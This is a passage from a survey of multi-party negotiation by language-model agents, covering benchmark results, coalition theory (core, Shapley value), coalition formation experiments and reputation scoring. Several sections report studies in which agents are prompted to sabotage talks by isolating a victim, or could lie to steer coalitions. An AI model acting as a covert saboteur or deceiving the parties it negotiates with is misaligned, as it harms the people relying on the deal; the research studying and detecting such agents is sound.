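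The best agent for a principal depends on which agents the other two principals use. If all three use MiCRO, each gets 0.84 on average (on a scale from 0 to 1) and none gains by switching. The same holds if all three use PonPoko, but then each gets only 0.75. Against one MiCRO and one PonPoko, however, MiCRO scored 0.63, the lowest of the four agents.

A strategy this simple probably shouldn't win, and Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues take the result as a sign that the competition's scenarios are so easy that they don't distinguish good strategies from adequate ones. De Jonge proposed MiCRO as a benchmark for such scenarios, not for practical use. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026) tested several programmed methods on synthetic games and on instances from real climate negotiations, where parties make binding commitments one after another. In these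 tests, no single method was best throughout, and the games got harder when interests conflicted more or when a party's goal was all-or-nothing.

### A six-party game for language models

A language-model agent reads its instructions and the recent messages and writes an offer, usually without following a concession curve. The best-known test of such agents with more than two parties is *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023), which adapted a role-play exercise from negotiation courses.

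Six parties negotiate over a building project, such as a sports complex on a harbour. They must settle five issues with three to five options each, which makes 720 possible deals. Each party has a private score for every option, with a maximum total of 100 per deal, and a private threshold that serves as its reservation value. One party leads the project and makes the first and last proposals. Another provides the budget. A deal must meet the thresholds of at least five parties, including these two, so each of the two has a veto. The researchers count 55 deals that qualify, 12 of which meet all six thresholds.

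The agents take 24 turns in total, four each, and see only the last six messages. Each reasons in a private scratchpad before it writes a public message. After the last turn, the lead proposer names a final deal.

In the cooperative version, the researchers told agents that any deal above the threshold is better than none. In the second version, they told a greedy agent to get as much as it could while still aiming for a deal. The third version includes a saboteur, an agent that scores more if the talks fail. The researchers suggested that it isolate one party by pushing deals that this party would oppose and others might support. In some runs they named the victim, and in others the saboteur chose one.

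When all the agents were cooperative, GPT-4 agents reached an acceptable deal in 81% of games and a deal that suited all six parties in 33%. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 20% and 8%. These results are now mainly of historical interest, and GPT-4's success ranged from 15% to 81% depending on which reasoning steps the prompt asked for. Mixing models also lowered the whole group's success, which fell to 50% when GPT-3.5 led a group of GPT-4 agents.

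Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, repeated the experiments with other models and corrected several scoring errors. Two open models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, succeeded in 90% and 95% of the cooperative games and found deals that suited all six parties in 65% and 55%. The table shows the success rates, in per cent, for the other versions. The GPT-4 column comes from the original experiments.

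| Version | GPT-4 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cooperative | 81 | 55 | 85 |
| One greedy party, not the leader | 57 | 80 | 95 |
| Greedy lead proposer | 27 | 45 | 50 |
| Saboteur chooses its victim | 63 | 90 | 85 |
| Saboteur with a named victim | 58 | 70 | 85 |

A greedy lead proposer lowered the success rate of all three models, which makes sense given its power over the final deal. The other rows are puzzling, since a saboteur seems to have helped GPT-4o mini reach agreement. Each percentage comes from about 20 games, so GPT-4o mini's 55% is only 11 successes, and chance could explain some of the differences. Even GPT-4's drop is hard to interpret, because deals in the sabotage games had to satisfy all five other parties, while deals in the cooperative games could leave one party without a veto unsatisfied.

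The damage to the victim is more consistent. Both teams found that the named victim scored lower than when the saboteur had no assigned target. A saboteur that fails to stop a deal may still make it worse for somebody, and the agreement rate alone would not show this.

### Does the game test negotiation?

In *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, García, Hájková and colleagues (2025) gave the lead proposer the public description of the game and had it name a deal without hearing from anyone. GPT-4o mini succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 80% when six agents talked. The description makes many of the parties' preferences easy to guess, such as that an environmental league will want less ecological damage or that neighbouring cities will want more compensation. Abdelnabi and colleagues had already found that GPT-4 could identify 61% of the other parties'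 preferred options before any conversation.

García and colleagues also point out that no agent in the game ever votes. A program compares the final deal with each threshold and records the result. The game therefore tests whether the lead proposer can find an acceptable deal, but not whether the other five agents would recognize one.

Success doesn't require a language model either. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues wrote a simple program in which each agent in turn changes the latest deal in its own favor, one issue at a time in random order, until the deal meets that agent's threshold. The program found an acceptable deal in 63% of base games, more than GPT-4o mini did. It found a deal that suited all six parties in 47%, more than GPT-4 did.

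The rankings also change from game to game. Mistral-Small, an open model, succeeded in 80% of base games but in none of the games in another set, where GPT-4 succeeded in 86%. A principal choosing an agent for a particular kind of negotiation can't learn much from a single score on this benchmark.

### Equal scores from different bargaining

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with people in a three-player trading game. Each game used chips of two, three or four colours, and each player began with ten of each colour. Green chips were worth $0.50 to everyone. Each player had a private value for each of the other colours, between $0.10 and $1.00 per chip. Players took turns proposing to swap chips of one colour for chips of another, with nine proposals per game. If both other players accepted, the software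 picked one at random to make the trade. The players therefore competed for trades but never had to reach an agreement among all three.

The researchers recruited 216 people for 144 games. Each person played two games and could keep the gains from one as a bonus. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024, and a Bayesian agent written for this game then played from the same starting positions. The Bayesian agent assigns a probability to each set of values the other players might have, and drops the sets that their responses rule out. It then proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself, taking into account the chance of rejection. People played only with other people, and each kind of agent played only with its own kind.

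Qian and colleagues measured each group's total gains as a share of the most that a planner who knew everyone's values could have achieved without making anyone worse off. In the three-colour game, people reached 59% and GPT-4o 62%. Across all three versions, the Bayesian agents reached 74% to 80%, while Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 42% to 45%.

People and GPT-4o reached their similar totals in different ways. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for, mostly in trades that would benefit them, and the other players rejected many of these offers. The language models often offered more chips than they requested, sometimes five for one, and many of their proposals would have lost them money. Other copies of the model usually accepted their offers. The Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they offered and were often rejected, but still came out ahead.

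Group surplus doesn't show this difference, because the surplus depends on who ends up with the chips, not on what they paid. Say a seller values blue chips at $0.20 each, a buyer values them at $0.90, and both value green chips at $0.50. If five blue chips change hands, the pair gains $3.50 in total whatever the price. At a price of five green chips, the seller gains $1.50 and the buyer $2.00. If the buyer pays eight, the seller gains $3.00 and the buyer $0.50. When all three players are copies of the same generous model, what one gives away another receives, so overpaying doesn't lower the group's total.

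A principal gets only its own agent's share of the group's total. Qian and colleagues warn that a generous agent negotiating with two tough bargainers could end up with very little, but they didn't test such mixed groups, so the size of the loss is unknown. Generosity also had a drawback within the groups they did test, where GPT-4o's agents often traded early and then lacked the chips for a better offer later.

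The Bayesian agent's success may not carry over to real negotiations. The agent knew how the game generated private values, and it correctly assumed that opponents would accept any trade that benefited them. Real negotiators may refuse a profitable offer that they find insulting, and they may remember it next time.

### Three errors

A poor result for a principal can come from quite different mistakes. The table shows four ways the warehouse negotiation could end and what each firm would net. Each firm's reservation value is 20, and all three must agree.

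| Outcome | Grocer | Brewer | Toolmaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| A: north, rents 140/110/50 | 60 | 30 | 20 |
| B: south, rents 50/110/140 | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| C: north, rents 120/80/100 | 80 | 60 | −30 |

**Accepting less than the reservation value.** The toolmaker's agent makes this error if it accepts C. Language models almost never did this in the two-party PieArena tests, but some do it often in larger groups. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) introduces a five-party successor to the Abdelnabi game in which agents actually vote, four votes are enough for a deal, and one party is a saboteur. Without its reasoning mode, GPT-5.4 Mini reached a deal in 99.5% of games, but in 68% of those deals a party accepted less than its minimum. With reasoning on, the share fell to 15%. For Grok 4.1 Fast, it fell from 46% to zero.

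*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) suggests that more capable models also make this error less often in two-party procurement. But a principal that can put a value on each deal need not rely on the model to avoid the error. A few lines of ordinary code can compare the deal's value with the minimum and block the acceptance if the value is too low.

**Missing a feasible deal.** If the firms end with no deal, they have missed both A and B. The toolmaker's agent might sensibly reject A in the hope of getting B, so a single refusal doesn't establish this error. The error occurs when time runs out without a deal. In Sarker and colleagues' games, the four honest parties always had a deal they could all have accepted and passed without the saboteur. Gemini 2.5 Flash still failed to reach agreement in 53% of games and Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning, in 58.5%. Two of the honest agents had instructions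 to bargain hard, which probably explains some of these failures.

Reducing one of these errors can increase the other. An agent that refuses more offers to avoid bad deals may also miss good ones. A raw agreement rate counts bad deals as successes, so an agent that accepts anything scores well. Excluding deals with a below-minimum acceptance lowers GPT-5.4 Mini's agreement rate from 99.5% to about 32% of games without reasoning, but only from 95.5% to about 81% with reasoning.

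**Leaving joint gains unclaimed.** Suppose all three firms accept A. They have a deal and none is below its reservation value, but B would have given each firm 10 more. The Abdelnabi game is a poor test for this error, because most of its acceptable deals can't be improved for one party without hurting another. García and colleagues count 62 such deals among the 77 acceptable ones in the base game (their total is higher than the original because they corrected a bug).

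Other tests suggest that the error is common. In Qian and colleagues' three-colour game, people and GPT-4o left around 40% of the possible gains unclaimed. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) tested buyer and seller agents on 160 tasks and found that they agreed easily but seldom came close to the best combined result. A Claude model did so 21.2% of the time and GPT-5.4 14.5%. Better guesses about the other side may not fix this, because *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found that modelling a partner and carrying out a strategy over several turns were separate abilities in language models. Each contract in *From Chats to Markets* was between a buyer and a seller, so an improvement had to suit only one other party, whereas an agent looking for B in the warehouse negotiation has to find a change that suits two others.

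This error is also the hardest for a principal to notice. The toolmaker can check from its own figures that A is no worse than its fallback, but it can't tell that B would have been better for everyone unless it knows what the grocer and the brewer would gain. A missed deal is hard to detect for the same reason. A researcher who wrote the score sheets can count both errors exactly, but in a live negotiation somebody would have to collect all the parties' private values afterwards, and the parties might not report them honestly.

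## Coalitions and the division of gains

An agent can make sensible offers and still lose its deal when someone offers its partners more. Cooperative game theory studies which deals are safe from such offers. It starts from what each group of parties could get by itself and leaves out turns, messages and votes.

A cooperative game consists of a set $N$ of parties and a number $v(S)$ for every coalition $S$, which is the total its members can secure without help from anyone else. A division gives each party $i$ an amount $x_i$. It belongs to the core if the amounts add up to $v(N)$ and no coalition could improve on its share by leaving:

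$$\sum_{i \in S} x_i \geq v(S) \quad \text{for every coalition } S.$$

The model assumes that the members of a coalition can split its value however they like. The three firms in the warehouse example can do this by adjusting the rent.

### A hundred to share and no stable split

Suppose the grocer, the brewer and the toolmaker have 100 to divide, and any two of them can decide the split. Each pair is then worth 100, as is the full group, and a single firm is worth nothing. A division in the core must give every pair at least 100, so the totals for the three pairs must add up to at least 300. That sum counts each firm's share twice, so the three firms would need at least 150 between them. They have only 100, so the core is empty.

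In practice, someone can always make a better offer to two of the three:

| Step | Grocer | Brewer | Toolmaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grocer and brewer agree to split evenly | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Toolmaker offers the grocer 60 | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Brewer offers the toolmaker 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| Grocer offers the brewer 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Both firms in each new pair gain from switching, and after three counter-offers the firms are back where they started. An equal three-way split would also be unstable, because any two firms could drop the third and take 50 each.

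A deadline or a binding vote would end the chain, but the result would then depend on who happened to be proposing. A penalty for leaving can also end it. Under an equal split, two firms have 66.7 between them. If breaking the agreement cost them 34, they would have only 66 to share, so they would stay.

Lloyd Shapley proposed a different way to divide the gains in 1953. Imagine the parties joining one at a time, in random order, with each receiving whatever its arrival adds to the total. A party's Shapley value is its average receipt over all possible orders:

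$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr).$$

When any two firms can decide, the first to arrive adds nothing, the second adds 100 and the third adds nothing. Each firm comes second in two of the six orders, so each gets 33.3. Shapley proved that this is the only rule that distributes the whole total, treats interchangeable parties alike, gives nothing to a party that never adds anything, and stays consistent when two games are added together. (It takes the list of parties as given, so a party that enters under two names may change the shares, a trick that a later section covers.)

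Those properties make the Shapley value a reasonable standard of fairness, but they don't stop anyone from leaving. Two firms that get 33.3 each still do better by leaving together and taking 50 each.

### A game with a stable split

The warehouse negotiation is more stable. The table shows what each coalition could net, in thousands of euros a year, if the smaller northern building is available.

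| Coalition | Best option | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Any firm alone | Present arrangements | 20 |
| Grocer and brewer | Small north building | 100 |
| Grocer and toolmaker | Present arrangements | 40 |
| Brewer and toolmaker | Present arrangements | 40 |
| All three | South site, March | 140 |

A division of the 140 is in the core if every firm gets at least 20 and the grocer and the brewer together get at least 100. The toolmaker can therefore get anything from 20 to 40, so the original south deal, which nets it 50, is not in the core.

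The toolmaker adds 40 in the two of the six orders where it arrives last and 20 in the other four, so its Shapley value is the average, 26.7. The grocer and the brewer each get 56.7. This division is also in the core, so here the firms can have both stability and fairness in Shapley's sense.

In the 1960s, Olga Bondareva and Shapley independently found a general test for whether a core is empty. With three parties, and assuming the full group can do at least as well as any split into smaller groups, a stable division exists exactly when the values of the three pairs add up to no more than twice the value of the full group. In the warehouse game, the pairs' values add up to 180, below the limit of 280. But if every pair could find a small building worth 100 to it, the total would be 300 and the core would be empty. Renting together would still create the most value, but no division of the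 rent would keep all three firms together.

An agent can run this test only if it knows what the other parties could achieve without its principal. The toolmaker's agent would need to know about the small northern building and what it is worth to the grocer and the brewer, who might well exaggerate its value.

### When parties care who is in the group

Sometimes the parties can't adjust the shares. A firm joining a research consortium may get whatever the consortium's standard terms provide, so its only choice is which consortium to join. Economists call this a hedonic game if each party cares only about who else is in its own group. The outcome is a partition, which puts every party into exactly one group.

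A partition is Nash-stable if no single party would rather move to another existing group or be alone. It is core-stable if no set of parties could form a new group that all of them prefer to their current ones. The two tests can give opposite answers. Suppose the three firms' payoffs are fixed as follows:

| Grouping | Grocer | Brewer | Toolmaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three together | 40 | 50 | 50 |
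| Grocer with brewer, toolmaker alone | 45 | 55 | 20 |
| Any other grouping | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The group of three is Nash-stable, because a firm that left by itself would drop to 20. It isn't core-stable, because the grocer and the brewer would both gain by leaving together. Once they have left, the partition is core-stable but no longer Nash-stable, because the toolmaker would prefer to join them. The other two would refuse, but Nash stability doesn't depend on their consent. Under a weaker test, individual stability, a move counts only if it leaves no member of the receiving group worse off.

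The firms end up with 120 in total instead of 140 because the toolmaker can't offer to pay more rent. This deal would go through if the agents could negotiate the shares as well as the membership.

Comparing every possible partition becomes impractical as the number of parties grows. Twenty parties can split into groups in about 52 trillion ways, and a computer checking a million a second would need about 20 months. A faster method finds the best way to split each small coalition and reuses those answers for larger ones. It takes roughly $3^n$ steps for $n$ parties, which is about 3.5 billion for 20 parties, or an hour at the same speed. But it first needs a value for each of the 1,048,575 possible coalitions, and a language model that took one second to estimate each value would need 12 days. The partition this method finds has the highest total value, but it may not be stable. Finding a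 Nash-stable partition is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method keeps the running time from growing impractically large in the worst cases.

### Language models choosing their partners

In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) had language models form groups by moving one agent at a time. The six agents, two each from GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3-70B, all models from 2024, had to group themselves to answer questions that needed mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. Each agent had a score between 0 and 1 for each skill.

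The value of a group was the average, over the three skills, of its best member's score, minus a coordination cost that grew with the number of members $k$:

$$v(S) = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{d=1}^{3} \max_{i \in S} c_{i,d} - 0.15\,k^{1.3}.$$

Each member received an equal share, $v(S)/k$. In each round, every agent said whether it wanted to stay or move, and one agent moved. A run ended when no agent wanted to move. Otherwise, it was stopped after 30 rounds and counted as a failure.

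The researchers' own prompt, Coalition-of-Thought, asks an agent to list the members' skills in its current group and the alternative, look for gaps and overlaps, estimate how well each group would perform, estimate how much effort coordinating would take, and then state a preference. The table compares this prompt with other methods, each tested in 400 runs. Consistency is how often an agent gave the same answer when asked the same question again.

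| Method | Stable partitions | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random groups | 28.3% | – |
| Direct question | 41.8% | 0.64 |
| Greedy rule (join the group with the highest payoff) | 52.1% | 0.71 |
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 58.4% | 0.74 |
| Majority of several reasoning attempts | 62.7% | 0.79 |
| Coalition-of-Thought | 73.2% | 0.86 |

Larger groups of agents were less stable. With Coalition-of-Thought, the rate was 82.3% for four agents, 64.8% for eight and 57.2% for ten. It also fell from 73.2% to 41.5% when the researchers raised the models' temperature from 0 to 1, which makes their answers more random.

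Guo and colleagues conclude that stability depends mainly on consistency, which makes sense given how they measured stability. They asked each agent three times whether it preferred each alternative and took the majority answer. An agent that always prefers a bad group will therefore pass the test.

Judging by the payoff formula, many of the agents did seem to prefer bad groups. Each agent would get between 0.51 and 0.57 alone but at most 0.19 in a pair, because the coordination cost outweighs the extra skill. Every agent should therefore work alone, but the groups that formed had 2.1 members on average. In a run the researchers describe as stable, a GPT-4 agent that was working alone joined a pair, which would have cut its payoff from 0.57 to about 0.04. The greedy rule should also have left every agent alone and produced a stable partition each time, but its reported rate of stable partitions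 is 52.1%.

The problem may be the formula. Groups formed with Coalition-of-Thought scored 0.81 in accuracy on the questions, compared with 0.72 for the direct question, so the agents may have had good reasons to work together. Either way, the 73.2% measures how often the agents said they were content, and is weak evidence of whether they were in the groups that gave them the highest payoff.

### Does the convergence guarantee apply?

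Guo and colleagues also prove that agents moving one at a time will reach a Nash-stable partition. The proof depends on several conditions:

- **Distinct payoffs.** If two groups give an agent different payoffs, the difference is at least some amount $\delta$.
- **Small errors.** An agent reliably picks the better group whenever the payoffs differ by more than $\varepsilon$, and $\varepsilon$ is less than $\delta/2$.
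- **Shared benefit.** Any move that helps the agent making it also raises the total value of all the groups.
- **Better members help.** Replacing a member with one that is at least as good at every skill never lowers the group's value.

The second condition fails by a wide margin, as the researchers acknowledge. They put $\delta$ at about 0.08, so $\varepsilon$ would have to be under 0.04, but they measured 0.14 for Claude 3, 0.15 for GPT-4 and 0.22 for Llama-3. The true gap also appears to be much smaller than 0.08, since the formula gives the first GPT-4 agent 0.182 with the other GPT-4 agent and 0.185 with the first Claude agent, a difference of about 0.003.

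The third condition fails easily outside the experiment. In the paper's example with one skill, a strong agent gets 0.85 alone and a weak one gets 0.25, but together they get 0.32 each. The weak agent therefore joins the strong one, the strong one leaves, and the cycle repeats forever.

For realistic agents, the researchers instead estimate the probability of reaching stability. They estimate that agents are consistent 86% of the time on close calls, which make up about five of the 15 decisions, and 98% of the time on the rest. They multiply the probabilities for all 15 decisions, then multiply the result by a 90% chance that consistent agents reach stability, which gives a lower bound of 35%. But the 90% comes from the experiment. The theory alone supports only about 38%, which brings the bound below 15%, lower than the rate for random groups. The calculation also treats the decisions as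 independent, although copies of one model may well make the same mistake.

Agents working for rival principals would violate further assumptions. The proof requires truthful answers. The researchers argue informally that lying usually hurts the liar, but admit that an agent might lie to influence which groups others join. The grocer's agent could claim to be happy in the group of three until the toolmaker had turned down other offers, and then leave with the brewer. Equal shares are also unrealistic when the parties are mainly negotiating over the division. Finally, a hedonic game assumes that what one group does doesn't affect anyone outside it, but the toolmaker could lose its subletting income when the brewer moves north.

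### Departures by two or more agents

Even a perfectly Nash-stable partition protects only against agents leaving one at a time. Several agents may still profit by leaving together, as Guo, first author of the coalition study, acknowledges in the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026). Guo leaves protection against this out of scope because it is harder to enforce. In the warehouse example, the south deal would fail through such a joint departure.

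The thesis gives a different guarantee for Coalition-of-Thought. With $n$ agents, the partition is stable with probability at least $1 - n\varepsilon - \eta$, where $\varepsilon$ is the chance that an agent errs within the two steps it can look ahead, and $\eta$ is the chance that two steps aren't enough. Guo measured $\varepsilon$ at 0.157 for GPT-4. Even if $\eta$ is zero, the guaranteed probability is only 53% for three agents and 6% for six. From seven agents on, the bound is negative, so it guarantees nothing.

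The thesis can't independently confirm the experiment. It reports the same rates as the paper (73.2%, 58.4% and 41.8%), but attributes them to groups of four, eight and 16 agents combined, while the paper attributes them to groups of six. Readers need to know which description is correct before relying on these figures.

For small groups, testing core stability directly wouldn't be much harder than testing Nash stability, though both tests depend on agents answering honestly. Checking six agents for Nash stability takes about 30 questions, since each agent compares its group with up to five alternatives. Each agent belongs to 32 possible coalitions, so asking all six to compare their current group with every other one takes 186 questions. If all the members of a coalition prefer it to their current groups, the partition isn't core stable. Ten agents would need 5,110 questions and 20 would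 need over ten million, so larger groups would have to check only the most likely defectors.

### Compromises written by a language model

The agents in these experiments could choose only their partners. In many negotiations, a coalition also needs a proposal that its members can support, and someone has to write it. Briman, Shapiro and Talmon (2025), in *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation*, gave this job to a language model, with democratic drafting of texts such as a community's constitution in mind. Their procedure works as follows:

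1. Every agent starts alone, with an ideal text. There is also a status quo text, which stays in force if nothing replaces it.
2. A mediator picks one coalition at random and the coalition closest to it. (A setting makes the mediator favor coalitions near the centre of opinion or far from it.)
3. The mediator proposes a compromise between the two coalitions' texts, giving more weight to the larger coalition.
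4. Each member of the two coalitions votes. In the simplest version, it says yes if the compromise is closer to its ideal than the status quo is.
5. Those who voted yes form a new coalition around the compromise, and the others stay where they were. In a stricter version, nobody leaves a coalition unless enough of its members approve.
6. The process repeats until one coalition contains a majority.

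The researchers measured how close two texts were with a program that converts each sentence into 512 numbers meant to capture its meaning. GPT-3.5 wrote ten sentences combining the two coalitions' texts, and the mediator chose the one whose numbers were closest to the weighted average.

The simulations used 10 to 1,000 agents, whose ideal texts were sentences of up to 15 words about dealing with global warming, also written by GPT-3.5. Three versions of the ten-sentence prompt produced a majority after 4.8 to 5.5 rounds on average. Asking for only one sentence took 7.5 rounds, and proposing a random sentence took 41.8. The language model helped a good deal, and choosing among several drafts helped further. But when coalitions had to approve departures and agents accepted only improvements, some runs still had no majority after 10,000 rounds.

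These simulations involved no people. The agents voted based on distances between sentences, which Briman and colleagues caution may not match preferences in every field. For example, two sentences about a carbon tax could be a short distance apart but differ on whether to have one. The mediator also knew every agent's ideal text, and no agent misrepresented its own. In a commercial negotiation, a firm would usually keep its ideal private or exaggerate it.

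The voting rule also makes agreement easier. Agents compare each compromise with the status quo, even after joining a coalition, so an agent will leave a text it strongly prefers for a mediocre one as long as the status quo is worse. The researchers suggest that in future work agents compare proposals with their coalition's current text, which would probably slow the process down.

### The party left out

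The mediator stops once it has a majority. The researchers measured the quality of the result only for members of the winning coalition, so a text that the majority loved would score well even if everyone else hated it.

They illustrate the procedure with three agents, A, B and C, whose ideals are at distances 9, 6 and 8 from the status quo. The mediator proposes a text at distance 1 from both B and C, they accept, and the process ends without asking A. The distances imply that this text is at most 4 from A's ideal, so A would have accepted it too and loses only its say in the decision. In another case, the new text could be worse for A than the status quo, and the procedure would still stop. A simple improvement would be to offer the winning text to everyone outside the coalition and look for a small change that would bring them in.

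Core stability doesn't guarantee fair treatment either. Suppose a deal worth 100 needs the grocer, who controls the lease, and at least one of the other two firms. The only core division gives the grocer all 100. If the brewer received even 1, the grocer and the toolmaker could leave and share that 1. The Shapley value gives the grocer 66.7 and the others 16.7 each, because the grocer can't do the deal alone. The grocer gets everything in the core because the other two are replaceable, just as a very patient veto holder gets nearly everything in the bargaining model described earlier.

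The calculation also has no place for harm to those left behind. If the grocer and the brewer take the small northern building, they net 100, which is 60 more than they have now. If the toolmaker then loses its subletting income of 20, the two could compensate it in full and still be 40 ahead. Nothing in the definition of the core requires them to, because the value of a coalition includes only what its own members get. (The same gap explains how a cartel can be stable while its customers pay for it, the subject of a later section.)

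A principal at risk of exclusion should therefore ask for protection before the others know which coalition they want. The toolmaker could propose two rules as a condition of joining the talks. No deal may bind a firm to less than its reservation value without its consent, and any two firms that leave must compensate the third for losses they cause. The grocer and the brewer might accept these terms while either of them could still be left out. Once they have found the small building, they have little reason to agree.

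## Learning whom to trust from past dealings

Parties that expect to negotiate again can also protect themselves by remembering how the others behaved. An agent can use that memory to compute a reputation score, which estimates how reliable a party is. When a negotiation among three or more parties fails, the agent first has to work out who caused the failure and whether they had a good reason.

### Firm or obstructive?

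Suppose all three firms must agree on the warehouse, and the grocer proposes the north site on terms that would net the toolmaker exactly its reservation value of 20. The toolmaker votes no. It may be holding out for the south site, where it could get 30 or more, or it may be a saboteur. The grocer and the brewer can't tell which, because they don't know the toolmaker's reservation value and a saboteur could give the same reason for voting no as an honest toolmaker.

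A decision rule that tolerates one no vote makes blame even harder to assign. Suppose four of five parties must accept a deal, and two reject it. Either of the two could have saved the deal, so in that sense they are equally responsible for its failure, but one may be a saboteur and the other an honest party that expected a better offer. A single vote can't show which is which, though a record of many votes might.

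### Three ways to keep score

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a formula that needs only two counts. A party with $r$ good and $s$ bad observations gets the score

$$\frac{r+1}{r+s+2}.$$

A newcomer has no observations and gets 0.50. Six good observations and two bad ones give 7/10, or 0.70. The plain share of good observations would be 0.75, but the formula stays closer to 0.5 when there is little evidence. With 60 good and 20 bad, the score is 0.74. (The name comes from the beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible rate of good behaviour is after these observations. The score is its average.)

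Parties can pool their records by adding up their counts of good and bad dealings. Jøsang and Ismail's method gives less weight to reports from unreliable sources. Suppose the grocer has never dealt with the toolmaker, but the brewer reports six good dealings and two bad. If eight of the brewer's earlier reports proved right and none wrong, the method treats the new report as 2.7 good and 0.9 bad observations, for a score of 0.66. If one earlier report was right and one wrong, the new report counts as 0.4 good and 0.1 bad observations, and the score is 0.55.

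A moving average is simpler still. After each dealing, the agent gives the other party a mark $z$ between 0 and 1 and updates its score:

$$\text{new score} = \lambda \times \text{old score} + (1-\lambda) \times z.$$

The agent stores one number per party, and $\lambda$ determines how slowly old behaviour fades. Evidence can also fade under the beta formula if the agent multiplies the old counts by a factor below 1 before adding new ones. The table shows how much fading affects the score of a party with six good and two bad dealings. Scores start at 0.5, and each good dealing is marked 1 and each bad one 0.

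| Order of dealings | Beta, nothing fades | Beta, old counts × 0.9 | Moving average, λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six good, then two bad | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Two bad, then six good | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

The moving average falls quickly when a reliable party starts dealing badly. It also rises quickly again once dealings improve. A party that starts with two bad dealings is back above 0.7 after three good ones.

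Both formulas leave open what counts as good behaviour. A behavioural rubric fills that gap with a list of things to measure. Sarker and colleagues wrote one for repeated votes in which two rejections defeat a proposal. Each measure has an innocent explanation:

| What counts against a party | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| It votes no when one changed vote would have saved the deal | The deal was bad for it |
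| Its own proposals attract few votes | It misjudged what the others want |
| It votes no alone or with only one other party | Its interests differ from the majority's |
| Its proposals often fail by a single vote | It came close and misjudged one party |
| Its votes contradict its stated priorities | It changed its mind, or the observer misread it |

The agent chooses weights for the five measures and combines them into an obstruction score between 0 and 1. It subtracts this score from 1 to get a mark, which it includes in a moving average. Sarker and colleagues caution that a bad mark doesn't establish intent.

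The rubric needs a full record of proposals, votes and reasons, so it would be useless with a secret ballot. The two formulas can work from private impressions, but parties that want to pool their counts must share records and agree on what a bad dealing is. All three methods depend on parties keeping the same identity from one negotiation to the next.

### Twenty games with the same saboteur

Sarker and colleagues compared these methods in TASMAN (Trust-Augmented Strategic Multi-Agent Negotiation), in which the same parties repeatedly play the five-party game described earlier. In each game, a company wants project approval, such as a permit for freight hubs in Chicago. The parties must settle five issues with four options each, which allows 1,024 possible deals. Seven to ten of these meet the minimums of all four honest parties.

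The parties take turns proposing for up to 15 rounds, and the others vote without seeing one another's votes. A proposal needs four votes to pass, including the proposer's own, and the first to pass ends the game. The saboteur has plausible public priorities and a secret threshold that no deal can reach. Its instructions include a warning that parties that constantly block deals lose influence, and that voting no achieves nothing when a deal is already failing.

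In the main set of games, two honest parties were told to bargain hard and two were told to be pragmatic. A second set had one hard bargainer and three pragmatic parties. Each group played 20 games in a row, and the researchers ran ten such series, called trajectories, for 200 games under each condition. Between games, each agent kept only a private score for each of the other parties, starting at 0.5. It did not keep transcripts.

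The table shows how agents performed in the main set without any scores. The last column is the share of deals in which at least one party accepted less than its minimum.

| Model | Games ending in a deal | Deals below a party's minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 47.0% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning | 41.5% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, no reasoning | 66.5% | 45.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, reasoning | 94.5% | 0.5% |
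| GPT-5.4 Mini, reasoning | 95.5% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, no reasoning | 99.5% | 67.8% |

Trust can't add many deals when agents already agree 94% of the time, and extra deals mean little when agents accept bad ones. The researchers therefore focused on Gemini and Grok with reasoning turned on.

The saboteur counted as detected when an honest agent gave it a lower score than every other party. Ranking the four other parties at random would detect it 25% of the time. By the fifth game in the main set, detection reached 82.5% to 100%, depending on the method and model.

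No method was best for both models. When the agents chose their own criteria, detection over all 20 games was about 98% for Gemini but only 75% to 89% for Grok. With the rubric, it was 74% to 77% for Gemini and 96% to 97% for Grok. The beta formula gave 89% to 95% for both, which makes it the safest choice for an untested model. With the formula, the language model only counts good and bad events, such as a confirmed compromise or a broken commitment, and ordinary code calculates the score.

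Under the counting instructions, a rejection or a firm position isn't a bad event by itself. This protects honest hard bargainers, but it also meant that agents recorded little against the saboteur. Its beta score stayed between 0.42 and 0.51, while the honest parties rose to between 0.75 and 0.80. The agents could identify the saboteur because it was the only party that hadn't earned trust. In a group with changing members, an honest newcomer at 0.50 would look much like the saboteur.

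Agents that bargain hard may also mistake sabotage for reliability. In one condition where Grok agents chose their own criteria, the hard bargainers gave the saboteur an average score of 0.56, compared with 0.31 from the pragmatic agents. Sarker and colleagues suggest that the hard bargainers often took steady rejection as a sign of reliability, while the pragmatic agents took it as unwillingness to cooperate.

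### Why accurate scores were not enough

Agents given only the scores and a short definition of them did not reach significantly more deals than agents without scores. The researchers then taught some agents how to use the scores. They told voters that an acceptable deal backed by trusted parties is probably close to the best they will get. They told proposers to satisfy everyone else when one party's vote is already lost, since a deal can pass with one rejection but not two.

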